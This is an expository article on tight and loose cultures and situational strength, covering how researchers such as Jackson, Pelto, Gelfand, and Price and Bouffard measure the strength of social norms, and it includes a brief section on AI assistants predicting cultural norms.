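# Tight and loose cultures: how the strength of social norms varies across societies and situations

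## What it means for a norm to be strong or weak

The rules people apply to an act depend on the setting and the country. A couple who kiss on the mouth at home bother nobody, but if they kiss during a job interview, people across the world tend to find it vulgar. In some countries, the subject is so sensitive that researchers cannot ask about it. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies. The research partners in Saudi Arabia and Kuwait had to leave out every question about kissing to satisfy local ethics reviewers.

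Social norms are informal, widely shared rules about what people should or should not do, which people uphold by approving and disapproving of one another's conduct. Unlike a law, a norm need not be written down, though a state may turn a norm into a law. Societies differ in how many norms they have, how clear those norms are and how harshly people treat anyone who breaks them. Psychologists call societies with strong norms tight and societies with weak norms loose. Settings differ in a similar way. A funeral, for example, gives people less choice in how to behave than a party does.

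Researchers mostly identify a society's norms by asking the people who live there. Each question in the 90-society survey presented a scenario, which pairs a behavior with a situation, such as laughing in a library. Participants rated it on a scale from 1 (extremely inappropriate) to 6 (extremely appropriate). The average of these appropriateness ratings in a society serves as the measure of its norm. Some averages hardly differ between countries. Mälardalen University's *Global study reveals similarities and differences between everyday norms* (2025) gives the example of listening to music on headphones, which people everywhere consider inappropriate at a funeral and acceptable on the street.

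A rating records what people think of an act but not what they do about it. A sanction is any penalty for breaking a norm, from a disapproving look to exclusion or legal punishment, and two acts with the same low rating may draw very different sanctions. Eriksson and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They measured norms through appropriateness ratings alone and left it to later work to study how confrontation, ostracism and gossip vary across everyday situations.

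### Disapproval, agreement and punishment

Someone who calls a norm strong may mean that people disapprove strongly of the act on average, that they largely agree with one another about it, or that they punish it severely. The three probably rise and fall together much of the time, but they don't have to. Suppose ten passengers in each of four imaginary societies use the scale from 1 to 6 to rate eating on a bus. The spread in the table is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance between one person's rating and the average.

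| Society | Ratings | Average | Spread | What happens to someone who eats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ten 2s | 2.0 | 0 | Other passengers stare |
| B | eight 1s, two 6s | 2.0 | 2.0 | Other passengers stare |
| C | ten 2s | 2.0 | 0 | The driver orders the person off |
| D | ten 3s | 3.0 | 0 | The driver orders the person off |

A researcher who collected only the averages would find the same norm in A, B and C, though a visitor would quickly notice differences. B and C match only in average disapproval. The average of 2.0 describes none of the passengers in B, because eight find eating as bad as the scale allows and two find it entirely fine. In C everyone objects to the same degree, and the penalty is much heavier. Society D has the mildest disapproval of the four but a penalty as heavy as C's, which could easily happen where a bus company enforces a rule that its passengers care little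 about.

Jay Jackson, a social psychologist at the University of Kansas, distinguished how strongly people feel about a behavior from how much they agree about it. In *A Conceptual and Measurement Model for Norms and Roles*, Jackson (1963) divided one kind of behavior at a time into steps and asked people to rate their approval or disapproval of each step on a nine-point scale. In a telephone company, for instance, the steps ranged from an employee who hardly ever overstays her lunch break to one who almost always does. Plotting the average ratings gives a curve, and Jackson preferred to treat the whole curve as the norm instead of only its highest point, the ideal behavior. The curve shows how approval changes from one step to the next, which a single number can't. Where people have a right to do something, Jackson expected others to approve only mildly up to the limit of that right and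 to disapprove sharply beyond it.

He drew two measures from the curve. Intensity is its average distance from indifference, ignoring the direction. If m₁ to mₙ are the average answers at the n steps, with 0 for indifference, then

intensity = (|m₁| + |m₂| + … + |mₙ|) / n.

If people's average answers for four lengths of lunch break were +3, +1, −2 and −4, intensity would be 2.5, the mean of those numbers ignoring their signs. Jackson called agreement "crystallization" and calculated it by adding up the variance of people's answers for each amount of the behavior, so a low total means high agreement.

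Jackson needed both measures because people can agree that something doesn't matter. He expected agreement to be highest on matters that everyone regards as personal and of no consequence to the group, where it would be odd to speak of a norm. He thought only high intensity and high agreement together were an adequate sign that a norm exists. Intensity can also be higher where agreement is lower. After asking staff in mental hospitals how much authority various people ought to exercise, he cautiously reported signs that, in some hospitals, staff who agreed did not feel strongly, while staff who disagreed did. Hospital staff are an unusual population, but a few such cases are enough to show that agreement cannot be inferred from strength of feeling.

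Punishment also has to be measured separately. Jackson compared the approving part of the curve with the disapproving part (in the lunch-break example, 4 points of approval minus 6 of disapproval gives −2), and he suggested that a group whose totals are negative across many situations may have a punitive climate. But these totals are based on feelings that people report about a hypothetical act, and people may never act on those feelings.

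Later researchers have sometimes combined these quantities into one measure. *Opinions as Norms*, a telephone survey about communication behaviors that borrows Jackson's model, multiplies intensity by crystallization to get "normative power", which it connects with the social consequences of departing from accepted conduct. Multiplying makes some sense, since a norm that nobody cares about scores zero however much people agree, but a strongly felt, contested norm can get the same score as a mildly felt, unanimous one. Ordinary language also combines different aspects of a norm's strength. Malle, in *Graded Representations of Norm Strength*, found in four studies that people consistently place "frowned upon" below "unacceptable", and "unacceptable" below "forbidden", so people evidently think of norms as having grades. But someone who hears that an act is "forbidden" cannot tell from the word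 alone whether other people detest the act or the police will enforce a ban on it.

### Tight and loose societies

Tightness–looseness applies the idea of strength to a whole society rather than a single norm. In *Differences Between Tight and Loose Cultures*, a survey of 33 nations, the psychologist Michele Gelfand (2011) calls cultures tight if they have many strong norms and a low tolerance of deviant behavior, and loose if they have weak norms and a high tolerance of it. "Deviant" here describes any behavior that breaks a norm, such as singing in a quiet library.

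*Where You Are Is Who You Are?*, a review of geographical differences in psychology, separates this definition into two parts: how clear and pervasive norms are, and how strongly people sanction those who depart from them. The two could vary separately, as in the bus table. A society might have rules for every occasion that everybody knows, yet forgive people who break them. The definition doesn't settle whether such a society is tight or loose. Placing countries on a single scale from loose to tight therefore assumes that clear norms and harsh sanctions usually occur together, an assumption that needs evidence.

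A single label for a country also hides differences between areas of life. Gelfand (2012) holds that all cultures have some tight domains and some loose ones, and suggests that a domain may become tight because people in that country consider it especially important. Her example is individual rights in the United States, which she otherwise classes as loose.

The distinction comes from anthropology. In 1968 Pertti Pelto published "The Difference Between 'Tight' and 'Loose' Societies", a comparison of 21 traditional societies. By Gelfand's account, he described tight societies as formal and disciplined, with clearly defined norms and severe sanctions for deviance, and loose societies as informal, with ill-defined norms and a good deal of tolerance. He rated each society on features such as political control, corporate ownership (property owned by a group), theocracy and the legitimate use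 of force, and turned the ratings into a tightness score.

The societies he placed near the tight end were the Hutterites (communal Christian farmers in North America), the Hanno of Arizona, the Lubara of Uganda and the Israeli kibbutzim. Those near the loose end were the !Kung of the Kalahari, the Cubeo of the northwestern Amazon and the Skolt Lapps, a Sámi people of the far north of Europe. The kibbutzim were traditionally very egalitarian, so a society can enforce strict norms without a steep hierarchy.

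Pelto also guessed that societies might be tighter if they had more people per square mile and depended more on crops. The reasoning is that farmers have to coordinate their work and keep to routines to have food later in the year, while people who hunt or fish can be less strict. Gelfand cites studies of child-rearing that fit this explanation. In them, the Temne of Sierra Leone, who farm, raised children strictly and the children conformed readily, while the Inuit, who hunt and fish, were lenient and their children conformed less.

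Pelto's comparison is weak evidence. It covers only 21 societies, and dense settlement and dependence on crops tend to occur together, so it is hard to say which of them matters. His ratings also lean towards institutions of control. Theocracy and the use of force bear more directly on punishment than on how strongly ordinary people disapprove of an act or how much they agree about it. Researchers have since tested a version of the theory on 86 non-industrialized groups from the 17th to the 20th centuries, as Maryland Today reported.

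In a passage that Gelfand quotes, Pelto suggested that life in tight and loose societies may just have different reassurances and worries. He allowed that loose societies might put less strain on their members, but he did not regard either kind as healthier.

### Collectivism and the content of norms

Tightness concerns the expectations that apply to everyone in a society, including strangers, and what happens to people who ignore them. It is easy to confuse with collectivism, which is the degree to which people feel strong ties and loyalty to the groups they belong to, such as their family. Someone with strong family ties may give up a great deal for a cousin but not mind when a stranger sings on the bus.

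Gelfand finds countries with every combination of tightness or looseness and collectivism or individualism. Japan and Singapore are collectivist and tight, while Brazil is collectivist and loose. The United States and New Zealand are individualist and loose, while Germany and Austria are individualist and tight. Germany and Austria are mild examples, since their tightness is close to the average of the 33 nations; Norway, well above the average, is a clearer one. Research that Gelfand cites found a correlation of 0.44 between tightness and collectivism in traditional societies, which means that either trait accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the other. A correlation of that size is compatible with many mixed cases, although researchers dispute how separate the two traits are in modern nations.

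Tightness is also separate from what norms require or forbid. Guests in one society might have to take off their shoes but be free to talk loudly, while guests in another keep their shoes on but must speak softly. If hosts in both societies agree on their rules to the same extent, disapprove equally of violations and send offenders home equally often, the two norms are equally strong. Two countries can also have the same rule but differ in its strength, if people are scolded for breaking it in only one of them. Travel guides that list local customs usually describe what the customs are but not how strong they are.

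### The question for a single AI model

A single AI model used in many societies has the same problem as a traveler, because it has to predict both what people expect in a given place and setting and how strictly they expect it. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, point out that AI assistants and social robots have to anticipate how people will judge behavior under largely unwritten rules. Suppose a woman asks an assistant whether she may refuse a dish when she first eats with her partner's parents. To advise her well, it has to take into account what guests in that country normally do, and whether a refusal would cause a moment's awkwardness, start an argument between relatives who disagree about it, or mean she isn't invited again. Underestimating a norm's strength exposes users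 to sanctions they did not expect, while overestimating it discourages them from doing things that nobody around them would have minded.

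## How situations limit what people may do

The idea that some settings leave people less choice than others entered psychology largely through an argument about personality. In 1968 the personality theorist Walter Mischel criticized researchers for studying traits, such as friendliness or diligence, while paying too little attention to the situations in which people act. In 1977 he asked when situations most affect what people do, and when personality does. According to *The Strong Situation Hypothesis* (Cooper and Withey, 2009), his answer was that situations matter most when they are strong, and personality matters most when situations are weak.

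### Strong and weak situations

According to *Dissecting Situational Strength* (Dalal, Meyer and colleagues, 2012), Mischel listed four features of a strong situation. People notice the same signals and read them in the same way, know which behavior is appropriate, have learned the skills to carry it out, and have enough incentive to do so. His example was a traffic light, whose color is a better predictor of whether a driver will stop than the driver's character is. Dalal and colleagues add that a yellow light is a fairly weak situation, in which daring drivers speed up and cautious ones brake. Mischel's example of a weak situation was the Thematic Apperception Test, in which people make up stories about pictures. The stories depend more on who is telling them than on the picture.

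He reasoned that shared expectations make people behave more alike, which leaves less for personality to explain. But more similar behavior doesn't necessarily make personality matter less. Suppose five guests, ordered from least to most extraverted, make 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 jokes at a party, and 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 at a funeral reception. The spread at the reception is a quarter as large, but the correlation between jokes and extraversion is the same. Personality matters less only if the situation reduces differences due to character more than it reduces differences due to mood, chance or who is sitting nearby.

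People may also behave alike for reasons unrelated to norms. *Proposal of a Nonlinear Interaction of Person and Situation (NIPS) model* (a 2013 article on aggression) compares strong situations to test questions that nearly everyone answers the same way, and applies the comparison to provocation. Almost nobody lashes out when the provocation is slight, but many people do when it is extreme, even where everyone disapproves of it. Researchers therefore need to know what people consider appropriate in a setting, as well as what they do there, to find out how strict its norms are.

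### A grid of behaviors and situations

In *Behavioral appropriateness and situational constraint as dimensions of social behavior*, Price and Bouffard (1974) used ratings to measure how much situations limit what people may do. Eriksson, Strimling and Vartanova (2023) describe the procedure in *Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States now and 50 years ago*. A group of students first kept a detailed diary for a day. The researchers took 15 behaviors from the diaries, ranging from quiet ones such as reading, writing and sleeping to disruptive ones such as shouting, belching and fighting. They paired each behavior with 15 situations, including a class, a church, a job interview, an elevator, a bar, a football game and the person's own room.

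That makes 225 combinations. In the main study, 52 undergraduates rated how appropriate each behavior would be in each situation, from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The average ratings for each combination form a grid with one row per behavior and one column per situation.

Researchers can then average the grid in two directions. Let a(b, s) be the average rating of behavior b in situation s, with B behaviors and S situations in all. Averaging down a column shows how much a situation permits, and subtracting the result from 9 turns it into a measure of strictness, the situation's constraint:

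constraint of s = 9 − [a(1, s) + a(2, s) + … + a(B, s)] / B.

Averaging along a row gives the general appropriateness of a behavior:

general appropriateness of b = [a(b, 1) + a(b, 2) + … + a(b, S)] / S.

Here is a small grid with invented ratings.

| | Funeral | Bus | Party | General appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talk | 3 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| Eat | 1 | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| Cry | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Column average | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
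| Constraint | 5 | 4 | 3 | |

The funeral is the strictest of the three situations on average, and crying is the least appropriate of the three behaviors. The average of the whole grid is 5, and the averages for crying and the funeral are each 1 point lower. Someone who knew only these averages would guess that crying at a funeral rates 5 − 1 − 1 = 3, but its actual rating is 8.

Statisticians call such a departure an interaction. Price and Bouffard found that differences between behaviors, differences between situations and interactions between the two each accounted for a substantial share of the variation in the students' judgments. In a separate article, *The Taxonomic Classification of Behaviors and Situations* (1974), Price sorted behaviors and situations into four groups each and found that some groups of behaviors were uniquely appropriate in certain groups of situations. A newcomer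 who knew only a funeral's constraint score would therefore know to be careful, but not that crying is acceptable.

### What a constraint score leaves out

The score depends on which behaviors the researchers list. If they drop crying from the invented grid, the funeral's constraint rises from 5 to 7 and the party's falls from 3 to 0.5. If they instead keep crying and add praying and standing in silence, both rated 9 for the funeral and 1 for the party, the funeral's constraint falls to 3 and the party's rises to 5. The party then counts as stricter than the funeral, even though the ratings of the original behaviors are the same.

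Because the behaviors came from diaries, the researchers had less room to pick acts that suited their theory. The ranking of situations also seems to stay similar when the list of behaviors changes. In *The culture of the situation*, Gelfand and Lun (2013) compared Price and Bouffard's results with the American part of the 33-nation survey of 2011, which used 12 behaviors instead of 15. For the eight situations in both studies, the rank orders correlated at 0.92. Constraint scores in the 2011 survey also agreed closely with people's answers when researchers asked them directly whether a situation had clear rules and required people to watch what they did.

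These checks make it unlikely that the scores merely reflect which behaviors were listed. But the lists share several behaviors, such as talking, kissing and arguing, and consist largely of informal acts that are unacceptable on solemn occasions. A list of ceremonial acts might rank the situations differently, as praying and standing in silence did in the example.

A more basic problem is that the grid records what people may not do but not what they must do. Most people would presumably rate both standing for a national anthem and drinking water on a hot day as very appropriate, though only the first is an obligation. Where custom demands wearing black to a funeral, a high rating for doing so makes the funeral look permissive, although the guests have less choice. Eriksson and colleagues deliberately left clearly obligatory behaviors out of the longer list they compiled for their own study.

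Researchers could address this by also asking how appropriate it is not to do the behavior. If people find it appropriate to stand and inappropriate to stay seated, standing is required. If they find both appropriate, people are free to choose. This would double the number of questions, and for some behaviors the alternative is hard to define. A guest who doesn't wear black, for example, might wear gray or bright orange.

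### The American ratings fifty years later

In January 2023, Eriksson and colleagues repeated the exercise with 555 American adults. They kept the original scale and the 15 situations, but dropped sleep from the list of behaviors because people don't do it consciously, and added others to bring the total to 37. To avoid tiring the participants, they had each one rate ten behaviors in five situations, all chosen at random. General appropriateness ranged from 0.71 for fighting to 7.70 for drinking water.

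They also asked how loud, aggressive, space-consuming and pleasurable each behavior was. An index combining the four answers accounted for 62 percent of the variation in general appropriateness. People tended to disapprove of behaviors that bother bystanders and to be more lenient about behaviors that the person doing them enjoys.

For the 14 behaviors in both studies, the ratings were generally somewhat lower in 2023 than in 1974, with the largest drops for fighting and arguing. The more a behavior could disturb others, the more its rating tended to fall, while its pleasantness made no detectable difference. Eriksson and colleagues explain this with a theory that Americans change their minds more readily when they hear that an act is harmful or unfair than when they hear that it breaks with tradition. Disturbing other people is a form of harm or unfairness, so this objection persuades more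 people over the decades. They predict that the ratings of disruptive behaviors will fall further.

Fourteen behaviors is a small number for such a conclusion. The samples also differ, since the raters were students in 1974 and adults of various ages in 2023. Eriksson and colleagues think this is unlikely to matter because, in the new data, the ratings of men and women, older and younger people, graduates and non-graduates, and liberals and conservatives all correlated at 0.97 or more. These correlations show that the groups put behaviors in nearly the same order, but the groups could still differ in strictness. If older people rated every behavior one point lower than younger people did, the correlation would still be perfect. Some of the general decline could therefore come from comparing students with a broader population. The difference in samples less easily explains why the ratings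 of disruptive behaviors fell the most.

Eriksson and colleagues compared behaviors, not settings, and didn't report whether church or the bar had become stricter. They tested whether a behavior's general appropriateness depends on the choice of situations by repeatedly splitting the 15 situations into two random groups. In the four planned splits, the two sets of averages correlated at 0.83 to 0.92. They didn't run the corresponding test for constraint, which would have required splitting the list of behaviors.

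### Four facets of situational strength

Appropriateness ratings are one way to measure how strong a situation is. Workplace researchers have used many others, including how much autonomy employees have, how closely managers monitor them and how much feedback they get. *A Review and Synthesis of Situational Strength in the Organizational Sciences* (Meyer, Dalal and Hermida, 2010) sorted these measures into four facets, which are clarity, consistency, constraints and consequences. The paper defines the facets for jobs, but the definitions apply fairly well to other settings.

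| Facet | The situation is stronger when | What appropriateness ratings reveal about it |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | People can easily find and understand information about what to do | A little: widely scattered ratings may be a sign of unclear rules |
| Consistency | The different signals about what to do agree with one another | Very little |
| Constraints | Outside forces leave people less freedom to decide and act | The most, but mainly about what is off limits |
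| Consequences | What people do has important effects on themselves or others | Some, indirectly: people dislike disruptive acts |

Signals can be clear without being consistent, as when two managers give an employee precise but opposite instructions. Consequences include more than punishment. Someone who handles explosives is in a strong situation even when no supervisor is watching, because a mistake could kill people, whereas a tour guide's mistakes usually matter much less.

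The average rating of an act mostly reflects how much the situation constrains it. The spread of the ratings gives some indication of how clear the norm is, but people who all know the official rule can still disagree about an act because they hold different values.

Dalal and colleagues measured the facets with a questionnaire that had seven statements for each, such as "On this job, an employee is told exactly what to expect." In two samples of workers, clarity and consistency were strongly correlated (0.81 and 0.74), but constraints were almost unrelated to either. A job can evidently have very clear instructions and still let people make many decisions themselves, so measuring one facet isn't enough to measure all four.

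### Does personality show less in strong situations?

Psychologists repeated Mischel's prediction for decades as if it were established. In 2009, Cooper and Withey traced it to its origins, examined the research behind it and found that the evidence fell short of the claim. They also proposed treating situational strength as a continuum, because personality affects how people see and react to even strong situations. Meyer, Kelly and Bowling (2018) think many studies support the general idea, but agree that psychologists often treat it as a truism.

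Part of the prediction is that people behave more alike under stricter norms. *The Search for Predictable Settings*, an experimental study, found that the higher a situation's constraint, the more people agreed about what they would do in it. This is evidence of what people expect to do, which may differ from what they actually do. Gelfand and Lun mention unpublished observations in which the ratings of situations correlated with people's actual behavior.

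Most tests of Mischel's prediction about personality come from workplaces. A 2009 meta-analysis by Meyer, Dalal and Bonaccio pooled earlier studies of conscientiousness (being organized, hardworking and reliable) and job performance. As Dalal and colleagues summarize it, the correlation was 0.09 in extremely strong occupations, such as operating nuclear equipment or driving a subway train, and 0.24 in extremely weak ones, such as writing poetry. Conscientiousness therefore accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation in performance in the strong occupations and about 6 percent in the weak ones. The difference is in the direction Mischel predicted, but the situation may not be its only cause. If nuclear plants turn away careless applicants, their technicians will differ less in conscientiousness, and that alone would lower the correlation.

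Judge and Zapata (2015), in *The Person–Situation Debate Revisited*, extended the test to all "Big Five" traits: conscientiousness, emotional stability, extraversion, agreeableness and openness. They combined correlations between personality and performance from earlier studies with descriptions of each job from an occupational database. All five traits predicted performance better in jobs where people had varied, unstructured work and freedom to make decisions. Only agreeableness and openness fitted the prediction that personality matters less when more is at stake in the job, such as other people's safety. Limits on how people work, which resemble the constraints facet, seem to weaken the influence of personality more reliably than high stakes do.

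They also found that particular demands bring out particular traits. Extraversion predicted performance better in jobs that call for social skills. A setting can make one trait matter more and another matter less, which a single score for strength can't represent. Sun (2019), in *Are personality traits contextualized?*, got weaker results in a related test. Across four studies, the difference in extraverted behavior between extraverts and other people was about the same whether or not the context was rewarding, and neuroticism was similarly steady across threatening and unthreatening contexts. A rewarding context isn't necessarily a weak one, so this bears only indirectly on Mischel's claim.

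The early weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic provided a test outside work. In *How personality and policy predict pandemic behavior* (2021), Friedrich Götz and colleagues used data from 55 countries to study who stayed at home. Medical Xpress (2020) reported that strict government policies reduced the influence of two personality traits. Mischel's reasoning implies a more general effect. Governments set the lockdown rules, often with legal penalties, so the result may reflect laws more than informal norms.

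The evidence on rule-breaking is the hardest to reconcile with the prediction. Dalal and colleagues surveyed 588 full-time workers about their personality, the strength of their job situation and two kinds of voluntary behavior: helping the organization, such as by assisting a supervisor without being asked, and harming it, such as by discussing confidential information with outsiders. The results for helping mostly matched the prediction. Conscientious and agreeable people helped more, and their traits made less difference in strong situations. The effect was small, adding at most about 2 percent to the variation the researchers could explain.

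For harmful behavior, all ten of Dalal and colleagues' tests went significantly in the opposite direction. Conscientious and agreeable workers did less harm than others in all situations, but the gap was wider in strong ones, and in one test this effect added 7 percent to the explained variation. The workers rated their own jobs, characters and misdeeds, so some of the pattern could reflect how they answer questionnaires. The researchers suggest that reactance, the urge to resist limits on one's freedom, may be part of the explanation. If so, tight control would restrain some people but provoke others to break the rules.

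## Measuring how tight a country is

A grid of behaviors and situations gives a detailed picture of one country's norms, but filling it takes hundreds of ratings. Psychologists who compare many countries usually want a single number for each, and the simplest way to get one is to ask people how strong their country's norms are. Gelfand and her colleagues used both methods on the same people in their 2011 survey of 33 nations, so their data can also show whether the methods agree.

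### Six statements about one's own country

The team collected its data between 2000 and 2003. After they discarded incomplete questionnaires, 6,823 people remained, about 207 per nation. The team counted 33 nations, treating the former East and West Germany as separate, and likewise Hong Kong and mainland China. None of the 33 was in Africa. About half of the participants were students. Local researchers recruited the other adults in public waiting areas and continuing-education classes, and nearly three-quarters of all participants called themselves middle class. Most national samples came from one or two cities. The Ukrainian sample came only from Odessa and the Pakistani sample only from Hyderabad, while the French sample was 111 people in Paris and nearby Cergy who answered in English.

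Participants rated their agreement with six statements about their country from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). One statement was "People in this country almost always comply with social norms." The table paraphrases all six.

| Statement | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| People here are supposed to follow many norms | Number of norms |
| It is very clear how people should act in most situations | Clarity |
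| People agree about which behaviors are appropriate | Agreement |
| People are very free to decide how to behave (reversed) | Freedom |
| Others strongly disapprove of inappropriate behavior | Disapproval |
| People almost always comply with norms | Compliance |

The researchers reverse-scored the statement about freedom, so that a high number always indicates tightness. A country's tightness score is based on the average of all six statements. That average combines disapproval and agreement, which Jackson treated separately, and adds compliance, which is about what people do. No statement concerns punishment beyond disapproval, although harsh sanctions are part of the definition of a tight culture. Participants described their compatriots, not themselves. Gelfand intended this because she regards tightness as something that people in a country perceive in common.

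Before calculating the scores, the team corrected for response habits. Some people agree with nearly every statement put to them, and this is more common in some countries than in others. The researchers therefore took each person's average answer to the entire survey and subtracted it from each of that person's answers. They then multiplied the national averages by 10 to make them easier to read:

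tightness score = 10 × (average answer to the six statements − average answer to the whole survey).

Pakistan was the tightest at 12.3, followed by Malaysia (11.8), India (11.0), Singapore (10.4) and South Korea (10.0). Ukraine was the loosest at 1.6, followed by Estonia (2.6), Hungary (2.9) and Israel (3.1). The United States scored 5.1, below the average of 6.5. The multiplication makes the gaps look larger than they are. The 10.7 points between Pakistan and Ukraine equal about one step on the original scale, such as from "slightly agree" to "moderately agree".

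Surprisingly, Norway (9.5) scored as tighter than Japan (8.6), and the United Kingdom (6.9) as much tighter than the Netherlands (3.3). The three loosest nations had all been under communist rule until about a decade before the survey, so people there may have been describing a time when the old rules had lapsed and new ones were not yet settled. But a communist past can't be the whole explanation, because Poland scored 6.0 and the former East Germany scored 7.5, slightly higher than the former West Germany.

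### How 207 people can give a stable average

People in the same country disagreed a good deal about how tight it was. The intraclass correlation, ICC(1), was 0.13, which means that 13 percent of the variation in people's scores was between nations and the other 87 percent was among people of the same nation.

To see how small 13 percent is, compare a country of average tightness with one that is one standard deviation tighter. If scores in both follow a bell curve, a random person from the tighter country will describe their country as tighter than a random person from the average one does only about 61 percent of the time. A country's score therefore helps little in guessing what any one citizen thinks.

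The national averages are much more dependable, because the quirks of individuals largely cancel out when researchers average over many people, while whatever the people of a nation have in common remains. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k people when the reliability of one person's answer is ρ:

reliability = kρ / [1 + (k − 1)ρ].

With 207 people per nation and a ρ of 0.13, the reliability of the national averages is 26.9 / 27.8, or 0.97, which Gelfand reports as ICC(2). It would have been 0.60 with ten people per nation and 0.88 with fifty. If researchers surveyed another 207 people in each nation in the same way, the two sets of national averages should correlate at about 0.97.

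A second sample drawn in the same way, from Odessa and again half students, would repeat whatever is peculiar to Odessa and to students. Asking more people reduces chance error but not this kind of error. Gelfand checked part of this problem by calculating each nation's average separately for students and for working adults. The two sets correlated at 0.83, and those for women and men at 0.84. So the ranking of nations changes somewhat, but not greatly, depending on which of these groups researchers ask. These comparisons don't show how people in villages or other cities would have answered.

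The team also reported an index of agreement within nations, which averaged 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what would result if people picked their answers at random. This appears to contradict the 87 percent, but the index depends on the number of statements as well as on how closely people agree. If v is the average variance of the answers divided by the variance of random answers (2.92 on a six-point scale), then for J statements

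agreement = J(1 − v) / [J(1 − v) + v].

With six statements, an index of 0.85 corresponds to a v of about 0.51. At that level, the answers to a single statement within one nation have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, which is more than the gap between Pakistan and Ukraine. With only one statement, the same spread would give an index of only 0.49.

### Twelve behaviors in fifteen situations

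The same participants filled in a grid like Price and Bouffard's from 1974. To make it work in many countries, the researchers started from the old lists, added behaviors and situations from new diaries, and had focus groups in each nation discuss which ones were relevant and translated well. They left out behaviors that are physically impossible in some places, such as running on a bus. The final behaviors were arguing, eating, laughing, swearing, kissing, crying, singing, talking, flirting, listening to music, reading a newspaper and bargaining. The situations included a bank, a doctor's office, a party and one's own bedroom. Each person rated all 180 combinations from 1 (extremely inappropriate) to 6 (extremely appropriate).

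Nations differed more clearly on the grid than on the six statements. Gelfand found an ICC(1) of 0.31 for situational constraint, which corresponds to a reliability of 0.99 for the national averages under the Spearman-Brown formula. This is partly because 180 ratings measure a person's views more precisely than six do, and probably also because the questions are concrete. Someone rating singing on a bus has to picture a bus, but two neighbors rating how clear "expectations" are in "most situations" have to sum up a whole country, and may have very different things in mind.

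Even so, the differences between nations are small compared with those between situations. In the American data, the average rating was about 3.5 points higher for one's own bedroom than for a job interview, which was stricter than a funeral. In a later survey of 83 societies with a similar grid, the strictest and most permissive societies were about 1.5 points apart.

According to the 2011 article, constraint and tightness scores correlated at 0.55 across nations, so each accounts for about 30 percent of the variation in the other. One sentence in the article, evidently by mistake, describes everyday situations as more constrained in loose nations. Average appropriateness is high where people permit a lot, but the researchers reversed the averages so that high values mean more constraint (note 22). The positive correlation therefore means that people permit less in tight nations, as the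 sentence before the mistaken one correctly states.

People in nations with higher constraint also described themselves as more cautious and dutiful, better at controlling impulses and adjusting to a situation, and fonder of order. To check that this was not merely because the same people answered both sets of questions, Gelfand randomly split each nation's participants in half, took the constraint scores from one half and the personality scores from the other, and got the same results.

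### What the correction for response habits does

Whether the two methods agree depends on the correction. The supplement to *Strict norms and perceived cultural tightness have distinct societal consequences* reanalyzes the 2011 data from 32 societies without the correction and reports a correlation of 0.05, practically zero, between the six statements and the strictness of people's ratings. Gelfand, by contrast, had reported that her results did not change substantially when the team used uncorrected answers.

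The discrepancy probably arises because the 180 appropriateness ratings must have made up most of the survey, so they largely determined the average that the researchers subtracted. People who find a lot of behavior inappropriate give low ratings, which lowers their average for the whole survey. Subtracting a lower average from their answers to the six statements leaves a higher tightness score.

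Suppose people in two countries give identical answers to the six statements and the personality questions, averaging 4. They differ only in their ratings of everyday behavior, which make up three-quarters of the survey.

| | Strict raters | Lenient raters |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer to the six statements | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Average appropriateness rating | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Average answer to the whole survey | 2.9 | 3.6 |
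| Tightness score | 11.3 | 3.8 |
| Appropriateness rating after the correction | −0.38 | −0.13 |

The first country gets a score close to Malaysia's and the second a score close to Brazil's (3.5), although their people described their norms in exactly the same way. The first country also has higher constraint after the correction, because its corrected ratings are lower. Across many such countries, the two measures would correlate even if tightness and constraint were unrelated. The personality scores went through the same subtraction, so their links with constraint may be inflated too. Splitting the participants into halves does not remove the problem.

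*Do Within-Subject Standardized Indices of Societal Culture Distort Reality?* uses the 2011 tightness data to argue more generally that this kind of correction can exaggerate the range of scores and create spurious relationships with other variables.

However, the uncorrected correlation may be too low. If people in some countries choose high numbers whatever the question, they will agree more with the statements about strong norms, which makes their country look tight. They will also rate more behaviors as appropriate, which makes it look lenient. This would lower the correlation between tightness and strictness. The true figure could be anywhere from roughly 0.05 to 0.55.

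Newer data suggest that it is nearer the lower end. *Strict norms and perceived cultural tightness have distinct societal consequences* compares perceived tightness, measured by people's answers to the six statements, with norm strictness, measured by how inappropriate people find everyday behaviors on average. Across the 83 societies in the later survey, the paper reports a correlation of only 0.10 between the two and treats them as independent dimensions. Response habits could also have lowered this correlation, but they would have to be strong to hide a close relationship.

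Gelfand tested whether a tendency to agree with survey statements explains her corrected scores. The scores correlated at only 0.16 and 0.14 with two published indices of that tendency in different countries, which is good evidence that it did not produce the ranking. The test does not address the other worry, that strict ratings of behavior have influenced the tightness scores.

Researchers could avoid the dilemma by asking about each point twice, with opposite wording. Anyone who agrees both that expectations are very clear and that they are very unclear is answering out of habit, and researchers can correct for that without adjusting the rest of the survey. *Do Within-Subject Standardized Indices of Societal Culture Distort Reality?* recommends this approach. The six-item scale has only one reversed statement, the one about freedom, which has problems of its own.

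### Do the six statements belong together?

Averaging the answers to six statements makes sense only if they reflect the same thing. Researchers test this with factor analysis, which looks for groups of statements whose answers rise and fall together. When Gelfand applied it to the 33 national averages, a single factor accounted for 62 percent of the variation. A statement's loading is roughly its correlation with the factor. Five of the statements had loadings of at least 0.68, but the statement about freedom had a loading of 0.26.

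The statement about freedom did even worse in China. In *Validation of the Chinese Cultural Tightness–Looseness Scale and General Tightness–Looseness Scale*, Leng, Ma and colleagues (2023) analyzed answers from 2,388 people reached through a health survey of new college students. Even after reverse scoring, the freedom statement correlated negatively with the total score (−0.31), so people who saw stronger norms in China also tended to see more freedom there. The researchers removed this statement and then the one about the number of norms, which had too little in common with the others. The remaining four, on clarity, agreement, disapproval and compliance, fitted a single factor well in a second sample.

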